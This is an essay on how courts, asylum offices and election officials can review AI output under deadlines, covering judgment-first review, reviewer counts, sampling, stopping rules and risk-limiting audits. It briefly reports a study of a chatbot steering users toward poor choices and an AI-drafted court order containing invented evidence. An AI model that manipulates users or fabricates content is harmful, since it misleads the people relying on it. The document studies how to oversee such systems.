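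Courts could find out in advance which of these uses save time without adding errors. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Martin and Ho, 2026) proposes a secure system, controlled by the judiciary, in which judges could test AI models. Judges could give a model the papers from emergency motions they have already decided and count how many important pages it fails to list.

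## Ordering the review so that people form their own judgment

In all three institutions, the reviewer often sees the AI's output before forming a view. A caseworker can open the summary before the transcript, a judge may receive a draft that already has a conclusion, and election workers mainly check the envelopes that the software could not match. An office can change this by deciding when reviewers see the AI's output, what they see and how many people look at each case, though each of these measures adds some minutes to the work.

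### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function makes people stop and think at the moment they decide. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and compulsory pauses. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI helped, but misread about a quarter of the pictures. Some of the 199 participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to ask for the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer before seeing it.

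When the AI had misread the picture, people who were shown its suggestion right away chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 64% of the time and the right one only 8% of the time. With the forcing designs, they chose the AI's ingredient 48% of the time and the right one 27% of the time. People working without AI got 49% of these questions right, so the forcing designs reversed less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by the bad advice.

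Overall, forcing hardly changed how often people found the right ingredient (57%, against 56% without it), presumably because they rejected some good advice along with the bad. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among the three forcing designs, so answering first may be no better than a 30-second wait. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which suggests that busy staff will look for ways around them.

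The usual explanation is anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little. Judgment-first review makes the reviewer's own answer the starting point, which protects her from the AI's mistakes but also makes her slower to give up her own mistakes.

Recent experiments have been less encouraging. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a task much like signature checking, with a system that was right 92.5% of the time. In one of its three experiments, 86 people compared pairs of faces. For some pairs they saw the AI's verdict at once, and for others they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. People were more accurate with either method than without AI, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the two methods.

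When people answered before seeing the AI's verdict, they gave in to wrong advice in 0.9% of all decisions, compared with 2.1% when they saw the verdict at once. But in another 1.9% of decisions, people who answered first made the same mistake as the AI, so they saw no disagreement to alert them. People avoided about 62% of the AI's errors when they answered first and 72% when they saw the verdict at once. These percentages are rough because each person met only three AI errors under each method. Still, the result is a good reason not to close a case just because the reviewer and the AI agree.

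*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested a different kind of forcing on 150 people whose chatbot was steering them towards poor choices, such as a more expensive hotel with lower ratings. A warning during the conversation reduced how often they followed the chatbot from 72% to 54%. When they also had to write a reply to the warning, the rate was 63%, which was not significantly different from either of the other rates. *AI Watchdog* also cites earlier work in which forcing failed to correct for a biased AI. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse.

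The evidence for reading the original before the AI's output is more favourable when the AI summarises a long text. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated products after reading customer reviews and an AI summary, in either order. Each summary had a positive and a negative version. The summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they read it first, but by 0.4 when they read the reviews first. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

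Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summary sometimes influenced them more. A caseworker may likewise believe that she relied on the transcript when the summary had shaped how she read it. The finding may not apply to asylum cases, because shopping is a very different task and four customer reviews are much shorter than a 50-page interview. But changing the reading order adds little work. The caseworker spends a minute or two writing down her own view and loses the head start that a summary would have given her.

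### Giving more time to likely errors

If the AI's mistakes are concentrated in certain cases, reviewers can spend longer on those. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether extra time helps. The researchers trained 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class, then showed them an AI's predictions, some of which the researchers had reversed. People rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds per student, and 67% when they had 25 seconds.

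No office can give every case the longer time, so Rastogi and colleagues proposed taking minutes from cases where the AI is confident and adding them to cases where it is unsure. If q is the share of unsure cases and T the average time available per case, the two allowances have to satisfy

q × t(unsure) + (1 − q) × t(confident) = T

For example, an official with ten hours for 20 cases can spend an average of 30 minutes on each. If the AI gives uncertain answers for five of them, the official can spend an hour on each of those five and 20 minutes on each of the other 15.

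The researchers tested this on another 479 people, giving some of them 25 seconds for cases where the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds where it was high. The extra time alone made little difference. When the AI's confidence was low and its answer was wrong, people with the extra time were right 37.5% of the time, about the same as people whose time was divided equally or at random. With the extra time and a message that the AI's confidence was low, people were right 43.8% of the time. Average accuracy over all cases was 61% to 62% in every group.

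A fifth group, which worked without AI and had 25 seconds for every case, got 62% of the same difficult cases right. So the extra time probably helps most if the reviewer uses it to form her own view before she sees the AI's answer, and knows why the case was given more time.

Dividing time this way gives the least attention to errors the AI makes confidently. Rastogi and colleagues therefore recommend a minimum time for every case. A language model that leaves a death threat out of a summary may give no sign of doubt, so an asylum office would need other warning signs, such as a very long interview, trouble with the interpreter or a summary with few references. It would also have to test whether these signs predict errors.

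### A verdict, an explanation or a link

A bare verdict, such as "refuse" or "no match", is the quickest output to read, but it gives the reviewer nothing to check. It can also pass on the AI's bias. *Just Following AI Orders* describes an experiment in which clinicians and non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without advice, but when a biased AI told them what to do, they chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

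MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* reports that less direct advice avoided this. The AI only displayed a flag if it detected a risk of violence, and people who saw flags kept their original, unbiased judgment. An asylum tool could similarly flag that two dates in a transcript differ, without marking the claimant as not credible.

Adding an explanation can make wrong advice more persuasive. Lin et al. (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, cite research in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, offer a reason. In their experiment, 200 people classified prices with an AI's help, and some also saw which features had influenced its answer. Greater transparency directly reduced how often people gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. But it also made them trust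 the AI's competence more and hold it more responsible for the result, which both led them to accept more wrong advice.

A link to the source lets the reviewer check the claim instead of judging how reasonable it sounds. Opening page 31 is much quicker than searching 50 pages for a threat. None of these experiments tested links, so an office should try them on its own files before relying on them. Links also don't show what the AI left out, so the reviewer still has to read the source first.

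The wording of on-screen warnings also matters. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people, mostly students, to pick the best five of ten job applicants using an AI's ratings. Participants had up to ten minutes for each of two vacancies, and the ratings contained three planted errors each time. One group read that similar systems make errors and that they should check all the relevant information. Another read that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to explain it afterwards. A control group received only basic instructions.

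For the first vacancy, people warned about errors opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information, compared with 8.3 in the control group. People reminded of their responsibility opened 10.5, not significantly more than the control group. Neither message significantly improved the choices, although people who checked more tended to choose better. People warned about errors also rated their own decisions more highly than the control group rated theirs. A warning takes seconds to read and is worth including, especially if it names the tool's known faults, but the office shouldn't treat it as a substitute for time to check.

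### One reviewer or two

Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of the AI's errors. If two people review a case independently, the chance that both miss an error is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so together they catch 84%. They will also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly questions 2% of correct results, the pair will question about 4%, unless the office acts only when both reviewers object:

| | Errors caught | Correct results questioned | Staff time |
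|---|---|---|---|
| **One reviewer** | 60% | 2% | 30 minutes |
| **Two reviewers, either can object** | 84% | 4% | 60 minutes |
| **Two reviewers, both must object** | 36% | 0.04% | 60 minutes |

Washoe County questions a signature only if two workers agree that it should. This rule protects genuine voters well, but a false signature gets through if either worker accepts it. An office therefore has to decide which error it most wants to avoid before it decides how to handle disagreements between reviewers.

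The 84% is too optimistic if reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose half of the AI's errors are obvious and each reviewer catches 90% of them, while the other half are convincing and each reviewer catches only 30%. Each person still catches 60% overall. Together they catch 99% of the obvious errors but only 51% of the convincing ones, which is 75% in all. In general, two reviewers who each catch a share d of the errors will together catch

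1 − (1 − d)² − r × d × (1 − d)

where r is the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, the reviewers are independent and catch 84%. If r is 1, they always miss the same errors, and the second reviewer adds nothing. In the example, r is 0.375.

Sharing the AI's advice tends to raise r, because the same fluent paragraph leads both reviewers towards the same mistake. It can also lower d. In the meal experiment, people who saw a wrong suggestion immediately found the right ingredient only 8% of the time. Even if two such people made their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of them was right would be only 15%, compared with 49% for one person without AI. So one reviewer who has not seen the AI's answer can be better at catching its errors than two who have.

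Having the second reviewer check the first one's answer might take ten minutes instead of 30, but the first answer then becomes another piece of advice. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier face-matching experiment in which people performed about equally well with advice from an AI and advice from another person. If the second reviewer caught only a quarter of the errors that the first had missed, the pair would catch 70%. That may be worth ten minutes, but it is well below the 84% that two independent reviewers would catch.

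A second clerk who reviews a judge's draft, as Wingate now requires, would add most by reading the parties' papers before the draft. Reviewers can still discuss the case once both have written down an answer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) found that people who oversee AI want such discussion. In the study, experts had 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had graded, or about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They asked for clearer responsibilities and a chance to compare notes with colleagues.

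### A schedule for 30 minutes, and for ten

Imagine a judge who has 30 minutes to check an AI-drafted order that refuses to stop a removal. She reads about a page a minute. Under judgment-first rules, she could divide the time like this, or use the shorter version if she had only ten minutes:

| Step | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| **Write down the question and the error that is harder to undo** | 1 | The form already states both |
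| **Read the parties' papers with the draft closed** | 15 | 5 |
| **Record a provisional answer, the facts behind it and a confidence score** | 2 | 1 |
| **Open the draft and compare its result and reasons** | 2 | 1 |
| **Check its main statements at the source, and look for missing facts** | 7 | 2 |
| **Decide, and note any change of mind** | 3 | 1 |

In the longer version, she can read the applicant's statement and the government's reply if they total no more than 15 pages. She then writes, for example, that she would stop the removal because a police officer threatened the applicant by name, and that her confidence is 4 out of 5. If the draft never mentions the threat, she will notice. In the seven minutes, she can make about 14 checks at 30 seconds each if the draft links to its sources, or about seven if she has to find each passage herself.

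In the shorter version, she cannot read both documents in full. The AI could help by listing the pages that matter, without a summary or a recommendation. She should choose at least one of the five pages herself, from the papers of the side the draft rejects, because the AI's list may leave out that side's best argument. She can check about four linked statements in the two minutes set aside for checking, so she picks those that would change the result if they were false.

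In both versions, the judge still does the reading before she sees the draft, because this lets her form her own judgment and gives her the best chance of noticing an omission. She also still writes down her answer first, since otherwise she can't easily tell later whether the draft changed her mind. Scoring her confidence takes a few seconds and shows where she is most open to influence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 answers, from 27 people, that differed from an AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. If the judge abandons an answer she scored at 2, she should be able to name the page that persuaded her.

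She should check the main statements even if the draft agrees with her, because a person and an AI can easily make the same mistake, as the face-matching experiment showed. A false statement in the order can also harm someone even when the result is right. If she runs short of time, she can skip comparing the rest of the draft's reasoning with her own.

### Whether an office can afford it

Managers may object that there is no time for this close to a deadline, and they are partly right. In the alien puzzles, hurried people who answered first avoided 56% of the bad recommendations instead of 41%, but took about a third longer over each puzzle. Over an hour, both groups would therefore avoid about the same number. For very short tasks, judgment-first review may gain nothing if it leaves other cases unreviewed.

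At those rates, answering first catches more errors per hour only if it lengthens the review by less than about 37%. This can be easier to achieve in longer reviews, because the reviewer has to read the source anyway. If the judge's review would otherwise take 27 minutes, spending three more to write down and compare her answer adds only 11%. In ten hours she could review 20 drafts instead of 22. If each draft contained one error and the rates from the puzzles applied, she would catch about 11 errors instead of nine. Real rates will differ, but an office can measure its own and do the same calculation.

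The objection is stronger if the AI's summary replaces most of the reading, because judgment-first review then gives up much of the time the office hoped to save. But the office would save that time by not reading the evidence, so the faster process would be signing off on a decision rather than reviewing it.

A very short deadline is also a reason to use AI before the end. In the essay experiment, people with ten minutes did better when they had a chatbot from the start, so the ten-minute schedule uses AI to find pages but still withholds its conclusion. With much less time, even this order stops helping, because a judge who has one minute with a long file can only write down a guess.

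## Choosing which cases to check when not all can be checked

An office that cannot review every case properly can use targeted checks and random checks. Targeted checks cover the cases where an error is likely or would do the most harm, so that reviewers can correct it. Random checks let the office estimate how many errors remain in the cases nobody will review. An office needs both, so it has to divide its limited review time between them.

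### Targeted checks and random checks

An office can choose which cases to check by multiplying the chance of an error by the loss it would cause. Suppose one asylum summary has a 10% chance of a serious omission, but the claimant could appeal from inside the country, so the loss would be 10. Another has only a 2% chance, but the Home Office plans to certify the claim as clearly unfounded, so an omission could lead to a wrongful removal and a loss of 100. A check that always finds the error would prevent an expected loss of 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. The caseworker should check the second file first unless it would take more than twice as long.

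This works only for errors the office can predict. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs and marks 200 of them as uncertain. If 15% of the uncertain outputs and 2.5% of the others are wrong, the first group contains 30 errors and the second contains 20. Reviewers who can check 100 outputs and recognise every error they see will find about 15 errors if they check only uncertain outputs, but about five if they choose at random from the whole batch.

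Now suppose the AI also leaves out threats whenever the claimant spoke through an interpreter, and gives no sign of doubt. The confident outputs now contain 80 errors instead of 20. Reviewers who check only the uncertain outputs will still find about 15 errors, as before. They can discover the new fault only by checking some of the confident outputs too.

If they moved 59 of their 100 checks to a random selection of confident outputs, they could expect to find four or five of the new errors and would almost certainly find at least one. If they split their checks the same way in a batch without the new fault, they would find seven or eight errors in all instead of 15. That is a large loss, but it is easier to justify when the tool is new, when the supplier has just changed the model, or when the papers start to look different because a deadline is close.

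### How many random checks are enough

If a share p of the outputs is wrong, the chance that n random checks find at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)^n

When 5% of outputs are wrong, 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding an error. Rarer errors need many more:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| **10%** | 29 |
| **5%** | 59 |
| **2%** | 149 |
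| **1%** | 299 |
| **0.1%** | 2,995 |

The rule Lijo uses relies on the same arithmetic. If 300 checks find no errors, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a tool with a higher rate would pass all 300 less than one time in 20. If 59 checks find no errors, the same confidence applies only to a rate below 5%.

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the batch, unless the batch is small. Three hundred checks are about as informative for 300,000 outputs as for 30,000. In a batch of 100 outputs with five errors, 45 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one, but that is nearly half the batch. Sampling therefore saves a large office far more time than a small one.

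These figures assume that a reviewer recognises every error. If reviewers catch only 80% of errors, a 5% error rate looks like 4%, and they need 74 checks instead of 59. An office should therefore give its random checks to people who have time to do them slowly, even if that means doing fewer.

The overall rate can also hide a problem in one group. If one claimant in 20 speaks a particular language, a random sample of 59 will include about three of them, too few to reveal anything but a very common fault. An office that suspects a problem with that language needs a separate sample of those cases.

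### Fixing the stopping rule beforehand

AI output usually contains some errors, so finding one is not a good enough reason to stop using it. Before anyone sees the results of the checks, the office should decide how many failures would justify stopping and what counts as a failure, for example a summary that omits or misstates a fact that could change the decision. Otherwise, a manager who learns of six failures with a week left before the deadline will be tempted to argue that two of them were minor.

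Suppose an office can accept an error rate of 2% but not one of 10%. It checks 100 random outputs and stops using the AI if at least five fail. It could also choose a stricter threshold of three:

| True error rate | Chance of stopping at five failures | Chance of stopping at three failures |
|---|---|---|
| **2%** | 5% | 32% |
| **5%** | 56% | 88% |
| **10%** | 98% | More than 99% |

The stricter rule would stop an acceptable tool about a third of the time, which wastes work. The looser rule would let through a tool with a 5% error rate nearly half the time. If the errors are irreversible, the stricter rule is probably better, provided there is time for the extra work.

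Staff also need time to read the remaining transcripts if the sample fails. Suppose an office has 500 asylum summaries and ten caseworkers who can each read for six hours a day. At 72 minutes per transcript, the figure implied by the Home Office's pilot, checking a sample of 100 summaries takes 120 hours, or two days. If the sample fails, reading the other 400 transcripts takes 480 hours, or eight days. Staff therefore have to start sampling at least ten working days before the deadline, plus the time they need to write the decisions. If they start with only five days left, they can read only 150 of the 400 transcripts and will have to decide the other 250 claims from summaries they have found unfit for use.

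Caseworkers can save time by ending the checks at the fifth failure. Home Office specialists found on first review that 22% of summaries were bad. At that rate, the fifth failure would come after about 23 checks on average, which is less than half a day's work for the team. Ending the checks early doesn't change the chances in the table, because five failures would have stopped the AI anyway.

Adding more checks after a disappointing result makes a tool with too many errors more likely to pass. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, an office can plan 299 checks and allow no failures, or plan 473 and allow one. If it plans 299 but extends the sample to 473 whenever it finds exactly one failure, the tool gets a second chance, and one with an error rate of exactly 1% would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. An office that wants to keep checking until it has enough evidence needs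 a rule designed for that.

### Risk-limiting audits

In a risk-limiting audit, election officials examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the reported result.

*A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong. A 5% limit therefore gives officials at least a 95% chance of correcting a wrong outcome. Most reported outcomes are right, so a 5% limit does not mean that one certified winner in 20 actually lost.

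The simpler method is ballot polling, in which auditors read the votes on a random sample of ballots. In one of Lindeman and Stark's examples, the reported winner has 60% of the vote. The auditors start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.18 for each vote for the winner, and multiply it by 0.82 for each vote for anyone else. They stop when the score passes 9.9, and they count all the ballots by hand if it falls below 0.011. The audit would end after 14 ballots if all of them were for the winner, but it takes 120 ballots on average.

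In ballot comparison, auditors check each sampled ballot against the voting machine's record of it. They usually need far fewer ballots, because every match, even on a vote for the loser, is evidence that the machine read the votes correctly. At a 10% risk limit with no discrepancies, they need 4.8 divided by the margin, or 48 ballots for a margin of 10 percentage points. They have to check 14 more if they find that the machine ignored a vote for the loser, or 70 more if it gave that vote to the winner.

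| Margin and risk limit | Polling, on average | Comparison, with no discrepancies |
|---|---|---|
| **10 points, 10% limit** | 480 | 48 |
| **10 points, 5% limit** | About 600 | About 62 |
| **4 points, 10% limit** | 3,860 | 120 |

Lindeman and Stark give figures only for the 10% limit. According to Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, the sample grows with the logarithm of 1 divided by the risk limit. At a 5% limit, both methods therefore need about 1.3 times as many ballots, or about 62 for comparison and 625 for polling. Huang, Rivest and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods*, calculated the polling figure directly for an election with 20,000 ballots, and found that the more efficient methods needed about 560 to 640 on average.

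Planning for the average number of ballots can be dangerous near a deadline. According to *rlacalc*, an online calculator for these audits, one polling audit in ten needs more than twice the average, and one in a hundred needs more than four times the average. Officials who expect to check 600 ballots might therefore need to check 2,400. A comparison audit's workload is much easier to predict if the machines counted correctly, and comparison, unlike polling, also shows which ballots the machines misread, as Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audit Methods* (2020) explains.

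Officials can cap the sample in advance and count every ballot by hand if they reach the cap. Huang and colleagues used a cap of 2,000 ballots. With a margin of 10 points, nearly every audit by the better methods finished before reaching it. With a margin of four points, more than half did not, so officials would have had to count all 20,000 ballots. As with the asylum summaries, officials should begin the audit only if they have time for the full count.

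Preparing for an election audit can take longer than the audit itself. To draw a fair sample, auditors need to know how many ballots are in each box, and they can't trust the machines' totals without checking them. Fuller and colleagues estimate that in large states, counting the ballots in each box takes 95% to 99% of the total time at moderate margins. They propose weighing the boxes to get a rough figure, comparing it with the machines' totals, and counting a random selection of boxes by hand. In their model of California with a three-point margin, this makes a comparison audit about 438 times faster.

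Auditors in Merced County, California, took two precautions in 2011 when they sampled ballots to check an election result. The county's voting system couldn't report how it had read each ballot, so a doctoral student wrote software to read images of all 7,120. The auditors published the software's readings before they drew the sample, so nobody could change them unnoticed afterwards. The four people present each supplied two digits to start the random number generator, so no one person controlled which ballots it chose. All 198 ballots in the sample matched the software's readings, and the audit confirmed the election of a mayor who had won by 194 votes. An office that samples AI output could likewise save a fixed copy first and let someone outside the team help draw the sample.

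### Audits in North Carolina and Florida

These audits test whether officials counted the ballots in the boxes correctly. Like a recount, they can't show whether officials wrongly rejected a ballot or accepted one with a false signature. Lindeman and Stark warn that without convincing evidence that the ballots are complete and unaltered, a risk-limiting audit might be "mere theater".

North Carolina uses several audits to cover different parts of the election process. In its main check of the machines, the state randomly chooses groups of ballots, usually two per county, and teams from both parties count one contest in each group by hand. The North Carolina State Board of Elections' *Post-Election Audit Report for the March 3, 2026 Primary Election* (2026) gives the results for 200 groups. The hand and machine counts matched exactly in 195. In the other five, no candidate's totals differed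 by more than two votes. Some of the differences arose because voters had used a tick or a cross instead of filling in the oval, and some were mistakes in the hand count.

By the formula above, if a fault affects 1.5% of all groups, a random sample of 200 has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected group. The sample could easily miss a fault confined to a few precincts. The check is also not a risk-limiting audit, because the sample doesn't grow when a race is close. But staff finished the check in time to be useful, since the board published the report on 25 March, the day its members were due to vote on certification.

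The state also compared the number of ballots with the number of people recorded as voting. In the counties that had finished this comparison, the two numbers differed by no more than ten. In a third audit, officials searched other records for voters who might have been ineligible, for example because they had died before election day, and sent the counties 80 early or absentee ballots to investigate. Some of those voters were eligible. This targeted check could find only problems that appeared in the records searched. None of the three audits re-examined mail ballots that officials had rejected.

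Florida lawmakers considered a much larger audit. *CS/CS/HB 991* (2026), in the version the Florida House of Representatives passed on 25 February, would have required counties to retally every race in every precinct with an automated system independent of the voting machines, and to publish the results before certification. It would also have ended automatic recounts and had people examine certain ballots instead.

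The bill became law without this audit. The Senate replaced the entire text on 11 March and the House accepted the new version the next day, according to the bill history on the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 991* (2026) page. The governor signed it on 1 April, according to Ballotpedia. The final act, published by the Florida House of Representatives, keeps recounts for margins of half a percentage point or less and leaves the section on audits unchanged.

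Florida counties audit their elections after they certify the results. They either count one race by hand in 1% to 2% of precincts or use an automated system in at least 20%, and they have seven days to publish the audit results. A serious discrepancy could still help a losing candidate in court, but officials would learn of it only after they had signed the certification.

### Sampling asylum summaries

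An asylum office could use much of this method, with transcripts in place of paper ballots. A specialist would read a randomly chosen transcript and list the facts that could affect the claim, and only then open the summary to check whether it included them correctly. Reading every transcript in the batch would be the equivalent of a full hand count. The office could define its risk limit as the largest chance that it keeps using the summaries when more than 1% contain a serious error.

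However, two specialists checking a summary against the transcript may disagree about whether a missing detail matters, whereas two people looking at a clearly marked ballot will nearly always agree on the vote. About half of the summaries that Home Office specialists rechecked after a failure or a complaint did not fail the second time. If specialists wrongly fail even 2% of good summaries, a perfect tool would appear to have six failures in a sample of 300. A second specialist who doesn't know the first one's verdicts should therefore review every apparent failure, and also some of the summaries that passed, since the first specialist may have missed something.

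The transcript can also be wrong, for instance if the interpreter mistranslated an answer, and a summary that repeats the mistake would pass the check. Even a perfect summary doesn't show that the caseworker made the right decision, and there is no reliable record of right decisions to compare against. Appeals provide some evidence, but only months later and only for people who were able to appeal.

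The greatest difference is that ballot-reading mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, while an omission in one claimant's summary cannot make up for an omission in another's. A few misread ballots seldom change who wins, so officials can reasonably tolerate an error rate of 1% in an election with a wide margin. In a batch of 1,000 asylum claims, the same rate means that ten people have a summary with a serious error. If reviewers approve the batch after checking a sample, any errors in the files they didn't check remain.

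An office with too little time to read every transcript could therefore start with the claims where an error would be hardest to undo. Suppose it plans to certify 50 of the 1,000 claims as clearly unfounded, which would leave those claimants without an appeal. Reading all 50 transcripts would take 60 hours, and checking a random 300 of the other 950 would take another 360. The total would be 420 hours, compared with 1,200 for reading all 1,000. If the specialists found no serious errors in the 300 and missed none, the office could be 95% confident that at most seven remained among the 650 unread claims. Any claimants affected by those errors would still be at risk, but they could normally appeal before removal.

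## Deciding in advance what happens if review is unfinished

Even a well-planned review can run late because a scanner breaks, a reviewer falls ill or a sample contains too many errors. The office has five options if this happens, and it should choose among them in advance, while nobody knows which candidate or applicant the choice will help.

| Fallback | Who has the power | What it costs | Who bears most of the cost |
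|---|---|---|---|
| **Extend the deadline** | Usually lawmakers or a court, sometimes the office | Delay | People waiting for the result |
| **Issue a provisional outcome** | A judge, or an office whose rules allow it | A second decision later | The side it restrains |
| **Choose the more reversible error** | Lawmakers, or an official with discretion | More errors of that kind | Whoever those errors harm |
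| **Decide without the AI** | Usually the office | Staff time | Staff, and people whose cases wait longer |
| **Let the default outcome stand** | Nobody has to act | Whatever harm the default does | The voter or applicant who needed a decision |

### Extra time for California's ballots

For the November 2024 election only, California required counties to accept voters' signature corrections until the 26th day after the election and, with narrow exceptions, barred them from certifying results before the 28th. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis written for lawmakers, mentions concerns that this made some counties prolong the process when they had no more ballots to count.

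A new law, AB 827, set an earlier deadline for regular statewide elections. Counties must now send notices by the 14th day, and voters have until 5 p.m. on the 22nd day to respond. Many counties had told lawmakers that 3% to 5% of correction forms arrived after the 22nd day, so the change could prevent some votes from being counted. But voters can at least know the new deadline in advance, whereas the old one depended on when each county chose to certify.

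A county must normally work on the canvass for at least six hours every working day until it is finished. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 827* (2025) doesn't pause the canvass, but it lets a county work shorter days once the only ballots left are those awaiting a voter's signature, provided it can still certify on time. This saves staff time while the county waits for voters, but it doesn't help a county that has fallen behind with its own checks.

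A second law does allow such a county more time. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 5* (2025) requires counties to count most ballots by the 13th day and publish the totals. That gives the public a provisional result while staff deal with slower ballots, including those with questioned signatures. A county that will miss the date files a notice giving its reason, and both the county and the secretary of state must post the notice online. In an earlier version, counties had to request an extension, which the secretary of state could grant, according to the Legislature's analysis of the bill, but under the final law a county in effect grants itself the extension.

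The extension applies only to the 13-day count. Weber (2026) reminded counties in *California Hits Major Election Counting Milestone Under New State Law* that they still had to report final results for the June 2026 primary by 3 July.

Hiring more people can make an extension unnecessary. KQED's *California’s Notoriously Slow Vote Count Picked Up the Pace This Election* (2026) reports that counties had counted 89% of ballots a week after the November 2026 election, up from 72% in 2022. County officials attributed the faster count to state money for staff and equipment. The figures don't measure how accurately staff checked signatures.

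### The Supreme Court's overnight order

In April 2025, the US government was preparing to remove Venezuelan detainees from Texas under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, accusing them of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua. On 17 April, a federal judge refused to issue a temporary restraining order. According to the detainees, officials handed out removal notices hours later and told them they would leave "tonight or tomorrow".

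Their lawyers asked the judge for an emergency order at 12:34 a.m. on 18 April. By 3:02 p.m. he had not ruled, so they appealed and also applied to the Supreme Court. At 11:52 p.m. Texas time, the Court told the government not to remove anyone in the group until further notice.

The Supreme Court's *Order in Pending Case* (2025) is four sentences and a citation, and it does not decide whether the removals were lawful. It was in effect an administrative stay, a brief pause that gives judges time to decide whether to order a longer one. The government's top Supreme Court lawyer called it that, according to the legal newsletter Executive Functions. Formally, the Court acted under the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts issue orders to protect their power to decide a case.

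The case did not concern AI, but an order like this would suit a judge who has not finished checking an AI draft. Such an order contains almost nothing to verify, whereas Judge Wingate's restraining order in Mississippi contained pages of reasoning and evidence, some of it invented. A judge can write four sentences herself to stop the irreversible event, then review the longer decision properly. In this case, the Supreme Court published its reasons four weeks later.

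Justice Samuel Alito (2025), dissenting in *A.A.R.P. v. Trump*, objected that the Court had acted within eight hours of receiving the application, before the appeal court ruled and without hearing from the government. He saw little evidence that removal was imminent, and noted that a government lawyer had told another court that evening that no such removals were planned for that day or the next.

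In its full opinion, *A. A. R. P. v. Trump* (2025), the Supreme Court replied that the government had also reserved the right to remove people the next day. Later evidence suggested that officials had driven detainees to an airport that afternoon and then brought them back. The Court didn't have all of this evidence at midnight, but it knew that an unnecessary order would only delay some removals, while a refusal might put people beyond the reach of any American court. The government was already saying that it could not bring Abrego Garcia back from El Salvador.

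That is a good reason for a short order, but Alito's complaint about hearing only one side is still reasonable. The Court could have partly addressed it by giving the order an expiry date, because provisional orders tend to last. In related litigation, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeal court, entered an administrative stay on 18 April 2025. The stay was still in force when the court ruled that August, and the ruling kept it in place for another 21 days.

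The Texas case ended without a final ruling on whether the government's policy was legal. In August 2026, the full Fifth Circuit dismissed the appeal because the government had removed all three named detainees under ordinary immigration law, as the Supreme Court had expressly allowed. Elrod (2026) explains in *W.M.M. v. Trump* that the court could no longer give them any relief. The law professor Steve Vladeck writes that, by every public indication, the government has removed nobody under the 1798 Act since March 2025. The temporary protection was therefore very effective, but it also restrained the government for 16 months without that final ruling.

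### Choosing the error that is easier to undo

British asylum law suspends removal during most appeals, because wrongly letting someone stay is easier to reverse than wrongly removing them. Parliament set this rule in section 78 of the Nationality, Immigration and Asylum Act 2002, which still lets the Home Office prepare for removal. But the public pays for many claimants' accommodation, and some people with hopeless cases appeal mainly to stay longer.

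Claimants have no appeal if the Home Office certifies their claims as clearly unfounded, so a sensible fallback would be to ban certification unless someone has read the whole transcript. If caseworkers ran out of time, they could still refuse the claim, but the claimant could appeal before removal. Caseworkers would still need to take care over refusals, since a claimant might wait almost a year for the tribunal to correct a mistake.

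Elections are more difficult because wrongly counting a ballot is harder to undo than wrongly rejecting one. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 3* (2025) nevertheless presumes that the signature is the voter's and that the vote will count. After one official finds a mismatch, two more must each agree beyond a reasonable doubt before the county can reject the ballot. To protect genuine voters, lawmakers accepted a higher risk of counting a false ballot.

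But a county can postpone the irreversible step. Under AB 827, accepted ballots stay in their envelopes until processing begins, and officials cannot reject a ballot once they have opened its envelope. If the software has accepted thousands of envelopes that nobody has sampled, the county can leave them sealed until an audit is finished. This slows the count but lets staff correct the software's mistakes.

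### Deciding without the AI, or not deciding

California lets counties use signature software but doesn't require it, so a county can switch it off without changing the legal standard for accepting a signature. In the earlier example of a county with 60,000 envelopes, staff would then have to check by hand the 53,580 that the software would have passed. Even at 30 seconds each, that would take another 447 hours, and the office had only 300 hours in total. Switching the software off is therefore realistic for a final batch, but rarely for a whole election.

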